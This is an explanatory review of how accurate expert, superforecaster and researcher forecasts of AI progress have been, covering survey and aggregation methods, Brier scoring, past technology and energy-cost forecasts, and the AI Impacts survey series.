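# How accurate expert and elite consensus forecasts about AI progress have been

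## What a consensus forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A consensus forecast combines a group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median or mean of its members' answers. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments, companies and the press listen most to AI researchers, experienced forecasters, business executives and economists. These groups forecast what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use and pay for them, and what will happen to growth and jobs. How accurate a consensus forecast looks depends partly on how the organisers ask the question, how they combine the answers, and what they compare the forecast with.

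A case from mathematics shows the difficulty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question described a system that receives a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one "without more input from humans". Around 250 people answered each question of this type, and their pooled forecast for this one gave an even chance by 2050. Less than three years after the survey, AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

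The forecast gave an even chance by 2050, which appears to have been 24 years too late. But those odds left some room for an early arrival, and one surprise cannot show that a group is bad at forecasting. Grace and colleagues also counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to, so the task became feasible in their sense before the announcement. But mathematicians directed OpenAI's agents, and a strict judge could question whether the phrase about human input allows that much direction.

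### Kinds of panel

Grace and colleagues ran a one-off survey, in which each person answers alone and nobody later scores the answers. The method reaches many people but takes little of their time. The organisers paid respondents $50 and estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes to finish the questionnaire. They had asked researchers most of the same questions in 2016 and 2022, though with a new sample each time.

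The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, surveys participants in rounds. They answer anonymously, a moderator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the group. The feedback also moves people's answers toward the middle, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who haven't seen each other's answers.

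In a scored tournament, the organisers decide in advance how each question will be resolved, then score every forecaster on the outcomes. Online platforms such as Metaculus work similarly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, credit such platforms with strong records on short, well-specified questions, but note that questions that can be resolved clearly are often narrower than the ones people care about.

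A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Because members stay on the panel, the institute can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In spring 2026, it could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had given nine months earlier.

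In an executive poll, managers report what they expect, often for their own firms, so their answers partly reflect plans they can carry out or drop. For a published economic consensus, a publisher or central bank averages forecasts of growth, inflation or employment from banks and institutes. Many of these forecasters can see each other's figures before settling on their own, which can lead to herding.

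Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers select for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Some did better than others, and Tetlock and his colleagues investigated this further in ACE, a tournament that the research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011. They called the most accurate few per cent of their volunteers superforecasters. LEAP has 60 superforecasters, some of them from that tournament, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His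 AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve fairly soon, but this does not establish whether that skill carries over to AI or to events decades away.

### From many answers to one number

The median is the middle answer, with half the group giving an earlier date and half a later one. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Forecast dates can't be earlier than the present but can be very far in the future, so the mean can be much later than the median. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In one group, the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050 and the mean was 2097.

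Answers of "never" can greatly inflate the mean. Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years, so one such answer in a hundred adds a million years to the mean. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw 2023 answers on when machines could do every occupation. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of this, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

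Grace and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging probabilities instead of years. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then averaged those probabilities across respondents for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. It need not match anyone's own view. If one person gives an event a 90% chance of happening by 2035 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither of them thinks the odds are even.

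A wide pooled distribution can come from forecasters who are each unsure or from confident forecasters who disagree. The experts in LEAP's 2025 results disagreed a good deal. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

The choice of average matters even for probabilities. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The ordinary mean is almost the same for both pairs (5.5% and 5.05%), although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. It is the better summary only if the forecaster who said 0.1% has good grounds for such a small number rather than being overconfident. Adamczewski prefers the median, with very low confidence, and would rather see two points of the distribution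 published than a single year. Combining the questions on tasks and occupations, he gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Probabilities, dates and quantities

A forecast may be a probability, a date or a quantity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports all three from the spring 2026 wave of LEAP. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this happens before 2100, the forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Experts also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model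 completes at a given success rate. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success.

A forecast can also be a range. If a panel's ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, about half of the true values should fall inside them. If far fewer do, the panel is overprecise, even if its central guesses are good.

Different forms of forecast are easy to confuse. In an earlier wave, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists who all expect 23% of their colleagues to choose a scenario may well think the scenario itself is very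 unlikely.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual accuracy measure for probability forecasts goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

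Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a model passing some benchmark by December, 60% to an AI company doubling its revenue, and 20% to a parliament passing an AI law. The model passes, the revenue does not double, and the law fails. The squared errors are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Their average, about 0.14, is the forecaster's Brier score. Someone who answered 50% three times would score 0.25. Someone who answered 100%, 100% and 0% would score 0.33 despite getting two answers exactly right, because the squared error on the wrong answer is 1.

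Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

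Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a panel is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance will happen. Checking this takes many questions, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

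Forecasts of dates need more care to score. Half of a panel's milestones should arrive before their median dates and half after, but three years into a set of twenty-year forecasts, every milestone that AI has reached will be ahead of schedule, however good the panel was. A fairer check includes the milestones not yet reached and uses the probability that the panel gave for each one arriving by now. If ten milestones each had a 20% chance of arriving within three years, about two should have arrived. If the milestones were independent, the chance of six or more arriving would be under 1%. They seldom are, since one advance in AI can deliver several at once, so six arrivals would be weaker evidence of a poor forecast than that figure implies.

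### Forecasts whose date has not come

A median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence cannot be scored in 2026 unless the event has already happened. Until it happens, the only evidence comes from related questions that resolve sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that questions which resolve quickly may have little to do with the long-run outcome, while those that matter most may take decades to resolve. They suggest using clusters of early indicators, each with its own link to the long-run outcome and little overlap with the others. They also propose reciprocal scoring, in which one team of proven forecasters predicts the median answer of another such team. This gives feedback within days, but it measures how well forecasters predict each other, so two teams with the same blind spot would score well even if both were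 wrong.

Questions about the near future do not always separate people with different long-term views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups scored about the same on questions about 2025, with a small and statistically insignificant edge for the later group. They seem to have had similar expectations for 2025 despite disagreeing about the years after it. A good score on next year's benchmarks is therefore some reason to trust a forecaster about the year after, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts for 2050.

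### What averaging removes

The case for asking a group at all rests on a short piece of algebra. Let t be the true value, x each person's forecast, and m the mean of the forecasts. Each person's error splits into two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t), disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves the average squared error equal to the average of (x − m)², which is the spread of the answers, plus (m − t)². Rearranged:

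squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the answers

For example, four forecasts of a benchmark score might be 40, 50, 60 and 70, with a mean of 55. The table shows the squares for two possible results, 60 and 90.

| Forecast | Squared error if the result is 60 | Squared error if the result is 90 | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 2,500 | 225 |
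| 50 | 100 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 60 | 0 | 900 | 25 |
| 70 | 100 | 400 | 225 |
| Average | 150 | 1,350 | 125 |

If the result is 60, the individual forecasts have an average squared error of 150. Averaging the forecasts reduces this by 125, to 25, so the mean of 55 misses by 5. If the result is 90, averaging reduces the squared error by the same 125, from 1,350 to 1,225, and the mean misses by 35. Averaging removes most of the error in the first case because two people guessed too low and one too high, so their errors partly cancel. In the second case all four guessed too low, and averaging can't remove the error they share. The best individual forecast is closer than the mean in both cases.

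Averaging more people's forecasts reduces their private errors but not the error they share. Suppose everyone shares an error of 10 points and each person adds an independent private error with a standard deviation of 20. One person's expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. For the mean of four people it is 100 + 100 = 200, for a hundred people 104, and for 2,500 people 100.16. Beyond about a hundred people, adding respondents barely reduces the error. If the 250 people who answered the question on unsolved mathematics had independent private errors, averaging cancelled most of that error, so a large miss on that question would have to come mainly from an error they shared.

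The identity holds for probabilities too, so the Brier score of a group's mean forecast is never worse than the average of its members' scores. It also gives a reason to distrust a narrow spread, because if forecasters move toward each other without learning anything new, the spread shrinks but their mean forecast gets no closer to the truth.

### Baselines and separate scores

A Brier score means little without a baseline, such as the score of a simple rule that takes no expertise. If five of 100 questions about dramatic events come true, a rule that answers 5% every time scores 0.0475, far better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A panel that scores 0.06 on these questions has therefore done worse than a rule based only on how often such events happen.

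For quantities, the natural baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues", and the second is often hard to beat. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about time horizons in April 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months, the pace METR first reported in 2025, would bring that to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. The median expert forecast was also 3.4 hours, so whatever the result, it could show little skill beyond extending the trend.

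Forecasts of AI capability, adoption and economic effect need separate scores. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects work and productivity. They note that a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The lag between stages is also uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

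A single overall grade would also let opposite errors cancel, even when they affect different users of the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

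## Reviews of older technology forecasts by experts

It is too early to score most long-range forecasts of AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's weaknesses. Forecasts from the 1950s to the 1990s are old enough to score, but forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often wrote vaguely, so scorers have to decide what the forecasts meant. The forecasts people still remember may also not represent what experts thought at the time.

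### Early predictions about AI

The best-known early predictions came from founders of the field, and their dates were all decades too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, speaking also for his colleague Allen Newell, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation.

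Their colleagues seem to have been more cautious. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to reach computing with "intelligence at adult human level". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reprints the results: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The table labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 44 of 62 respondents (71%) expected it to take fifty years or more. If they are percentages, answers of fifty years or more still outnumber shorter ones by more than two to one.

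The 18 people who answered ten or twenty years were too optimistic. Fifty years after the poll was around 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so whether the fifty-year group was right depends on what counts as adult human intelligence.

Later polls were more cautious. In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop there that gave AI its name. The organisers asked participants when machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who answered, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2030 for an even chance that a machine could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds. Language models were passing much harder exams by 2023. The group was small, but its members were unusually interested in general AI,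 and even their forecast seems to have been too late.

The largest collection of early predictions is in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year an author gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If an author gave a date only for AI somewhat below or above human level, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. He also had to decide whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. Under these rules, a poll of dozens of researchers counts as one prediction, as does a remark by one journalist.

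The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. They also clustered, with many putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting better than non-experts. They also found no support for the popular idea that people expect AI just before the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

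Their comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the research group AI Impacts explains that the public dataset has no column for whether a person is an expert. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used a column about how each author reached the prediction, in which 62 entries had the label "expert authority". The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error. Armstrong later divided the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

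| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups do look different. Researchers who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because people who think a goal is near are more willing to work on it.

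The clustering remains after the correction in every group except "others". If people in 1970, 1990 and 2010 all answer "about twenty years", their answers give little information about when AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that older and newer predictions have similar distributions, apart from the very oldest, and treats this as weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding to new information. The resemblance to the failed predictions is less informative, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed. Someone who in 1980 predicted AI for 2050 could not appear among the failures. The collection probably leans toward early dates too, since people who thought AI was remote had less reason to publish a date. Michie's poll avoided part of that problem by asking both optimists and sceptics.

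### Long-range forecasts of technology in general

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method for a long-range forecasting study at RAND, with panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. The automation panel's median date for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 was around 1990, which was too early.

Few people have graded Delphi forecasts after thirty years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes one case from mental health care. A 1981 study predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not, and thirty years later 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

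Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys on technology since 1971, and its science policy institute has since asked experts which of the forecast developments happened. About two decades after the first survey, they judged that roughly two-thirds of its developments had been at least partly realised, and far fewer fully realised. The success rate depends heavily on how much partial success counts. It also measures only whether a development had happened by the time of the check, which is an easier test than whether it happened when the panel expected.

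In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts grade the list. They rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and an item passed if its average rating was at least the second-best grade. About 45% passed. The judges gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave the lowest marks to human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. They disagreed most over vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

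Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher success rate. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser works out how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They also separately listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 forecasts on the main list were supposed to be more likely than these, so at least 83 should have come true. Muehlhauser concludes that the two were hugely overconfident, though he notes that they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. There is also no baseline, such as a poll of other experts from 1967, for judging how difficult the forecasts were.

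Accuracy varied widely across the nine groups into which Albright divided the innovations. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other group. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because, in 1967, its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were growing.

Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military forecasts. They took 81 statements about 2020 from 1990s publications, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements, with at least four judging each one, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as available if anyone in any developed country had demonstrated a complete system in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally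 adopted the prevailing view but gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

Several of these choices may have raised the score. Kott and Perconti left out publications with few technical details and statements too vague to grade, which probably removed some weak forecasters. They also turned conditional statements into unconditional predictions, which could have raised or lowered the score. At the time, Perconti directed the Army Research Laboratory and Kott was its chief scientist, so both had a professional interest in whether long-range forecasts are useful for planning research. The result also depends on the measure used. Accuracy is 81% if half credit or better counts as correct, and 89% if a forecast only has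 to point to a promising area of research.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported a much lower figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would pass if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer ones, even though the rule gave longer forecasts more years of leeway.

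That 14% is not really comparable with Kott and Perconti's 76%. If a 1995 forecast expected a technology in 2020 and it arrived in 2005, the forecast would pass Kott and Perconti's test but fail the one Fye and colleagues used. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead, which are the kind Kott and Perconti studied. To deal with ambiguity, Fye and colleagues assessed how much interpretation it took to get measurable data from a forecast. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They report that quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones.

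Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between two kinds of progress may explain why general forecasters did so well on computing while AI researchers did so badly on their own part of it. Progress by "grind" comes from a great deal of steady work and money, while other progress needs a new insight. They think people predict grind fairly well, and their main example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom try to forecast when someone will solve a major problem. Putting computers into every business mainly took cheaper and better machines, while human-level AI in 1967 needed methods that nobody had yet found. The distinction fits the record, but it is hard to use in advance because a forecaster has to know whether progress depends on a new insight.

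### Experts against simple models of energy costs

Cost forecasts avoid much of the trouble with vague wording because both the forecast and the result are numbers. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of simple statistical models. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, lists the technologies in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water.

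The expert forecasts came from structured surveys in which specialists gave a central estimate and a range of possible future costs. The paper's accompanying database holds 25 sets of these forecasts from 2007 to 2016, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a climate research centre linked to one of the authors. Meng and colleagues also used four statistical models to generate forecasts starting in various past years, then compared the expert and model forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts covered at most ten years.

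The models used one of two rules. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to the total amount that producers have ever made:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, a is a constant that sets the scale, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, and three doublings cut it roughly in half. The other rule generalises Moore's law and assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. A technology whose cost falls by 10% a year would cost about half as much after seven years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

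Meng and colleagues checked whether the actual cost in 2019 fell between a forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles, as it should about nine times in ten. It did so much more often for the models' forecasts than for the experts'. The models' medians were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so the experts' ranges may still be too narrow.

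For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual 2019 cost, so both underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the whole energy sector, as government policies and market forces pushed costs down faster than before. A model that continues a past trend would miss such a change.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that the large models behind many climate studies projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over a decade, the projected rate would cut costs by 23% and the actual rate by 80%. Unlike the trend models that Meng and colleagues tested, these models often included a minimum cost set by their builders, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

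For *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading wind power experts. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* found that costs five years later were below even the low estimates to which the experts had given a 10% chance. Onshore costs had fallen by 35 to 46% per doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-run rate, so extending the long-run trend would also have been too pessimistic.

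The comparison by Meng and colleagues covers only six technologies, and a policy that helps one clean technology often helps the others, so the five misses in the same direction are not five independent pieces of evidence. Meng and colleagues also needed an observed cost for 2019, which excludes any technology that stalled before reaching the market. This could bias the comparison, because experts would have been too optimistic about those technologies. Meng and colleagues don't claim that models beat experts in general.

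Experts may do better when the question is closer to what they know. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, then used past data on similar technologies to turn those ratings into a range of costs. In a test on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Those costs were already known, so new technologies would be a harder test.

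### The direction of the errors

Old lists of predicted inventions make experts look too optimistic partly because graders check whether the listed inventions arrived but ignore the ones that the forecasters left out. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation of their study than the ambiguous wording. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, counted both overly hopeful choices and missed successes for the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had selected. Only four of the magazine's choices had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies that it had not chosen passed that mark, including three with sales above $100 billion.

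Cost forecasts can be too high or too low, so they are better evidence of bias. The direction of error varies even within the energy sector. Experts were mostly too pessimistic about wind and solar power, but forecasters in a 2022 tournament overestimated progress in some other climate technologies.

AI's founders made predictions that were far too optimistic, and so did the more hopeful minority in Michie's poll. The 2009 forecast about a school exam was too pessimistic, and came after decades in which many AI researchers had grown wary of predicting early dates.

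## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would match people at work. Two groups had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, which one or both men had helped to organise. The other two were members of the Greek association for AI and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied.

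*Future progress in artificial intelligence* defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the 29 most-cited authors who replied, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most, allowing more than one choice. Cognitive science came first with 48%. About 40% picked artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. Today's leading systems rely mainly on those last three, but fewer than half of respondents picked each one.

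### Four rounds of the same survey

The poll was small and included both philosophers and engineers. In 2016 AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, began a larger series of surveys with collaborators. They invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and from 2023 they also invited authors from three other conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists how many people answered in each round.

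| Survey taken | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In this series, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, so the later date in the 2016 survey doesn't mean researchers had grown more pessimistic.

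The organisers also ask about full automation of labour, which respondents put decades later than HLMI, and about the risks of advanced AI. In 2023 they asked about four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They also ask about specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and listed 32 of these in 2016 and 2022 and 39 in 2023. To keep the questionnaire short, they give each person a random selection, which in 2023 included four of the tasks. That year, 1,714 people answered the question on HLMI.

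For the latest round, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. They removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents, and published the results in September 2026. They warn that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from.

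Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in 2019 of people who had answered in 2016, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked when machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant work. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so their dates don't fit into the series above.

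Published accounts differ slightly on the HLMI dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts originally reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues recalculated it as 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning. For the 2016 survey, some accounts give 2056 instead of 2061. The 2056 date appears to come from the median answer to one version of the question, which was 40 years, while the 2061 date comes from the averaged distribution, which combines both versions.

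### When the HLMI date moved

Between 2016 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 19 years earlier. It moved by only one year from 2016 to 2022, a period that included the releases of GPT-2 and the image generator DALL-E. It then moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were little more than a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those rounds. The date moved another five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024.

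A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain the jump. Grace and colleagues report that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion. They also asked the question in two versions, one of which regularly produces later dates. Even the answers to that version put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both versions combined in 2022.

Dates for individual tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the even-odds date came forward by an average of one year, with 21 dates moving earlier and 11 later. Part of the difference arises because a task forecast for 2028 can't come forward by 13 years. The proportional changes are closer. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, and a task that was six years away in 2022 and came forward by one year would have lost more than a third of its wait by the next survey.

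Opinion has probably moved again since 2024. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll was small, and it can't extend the AI Impacts series because it used a much easier standard. Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, while AI Impacts asked about one that does every task better and more cheaply than people.

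### Scoring the 2016 tasks

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but the forecast dates for many of the individual tasks have passed. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks in the first round. For each task, he used the median number of years that respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it.

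In the survey, a task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore allowed a year for the work. He couldn't see inside laboratories, so he looked for public achievements. He was writing in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, and checked the tasks that respondents had expected to become feasible within five and a half years.

By that point, one task had a chance above 90%, seven had a chance between 50% and 89%, 20 had a chance between 10% and 49%, and four had a chance below 10%. Levermore assigned a rough probability to each and added them up, which gave about nine expected successes. He judged that ten tasks had succeeded, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

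The respondents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. Levermore tested whether assuming a different overall pace would have improved the score. Making every predicted wait 1.2 times longer raised it to 0.25, and making every wait 1.2 times shorter raised it to 0.21. A factor of 1.5 in either direction gave 0.26 or 0.27. The respondents' sense of the general pace in those years was therefore about right.

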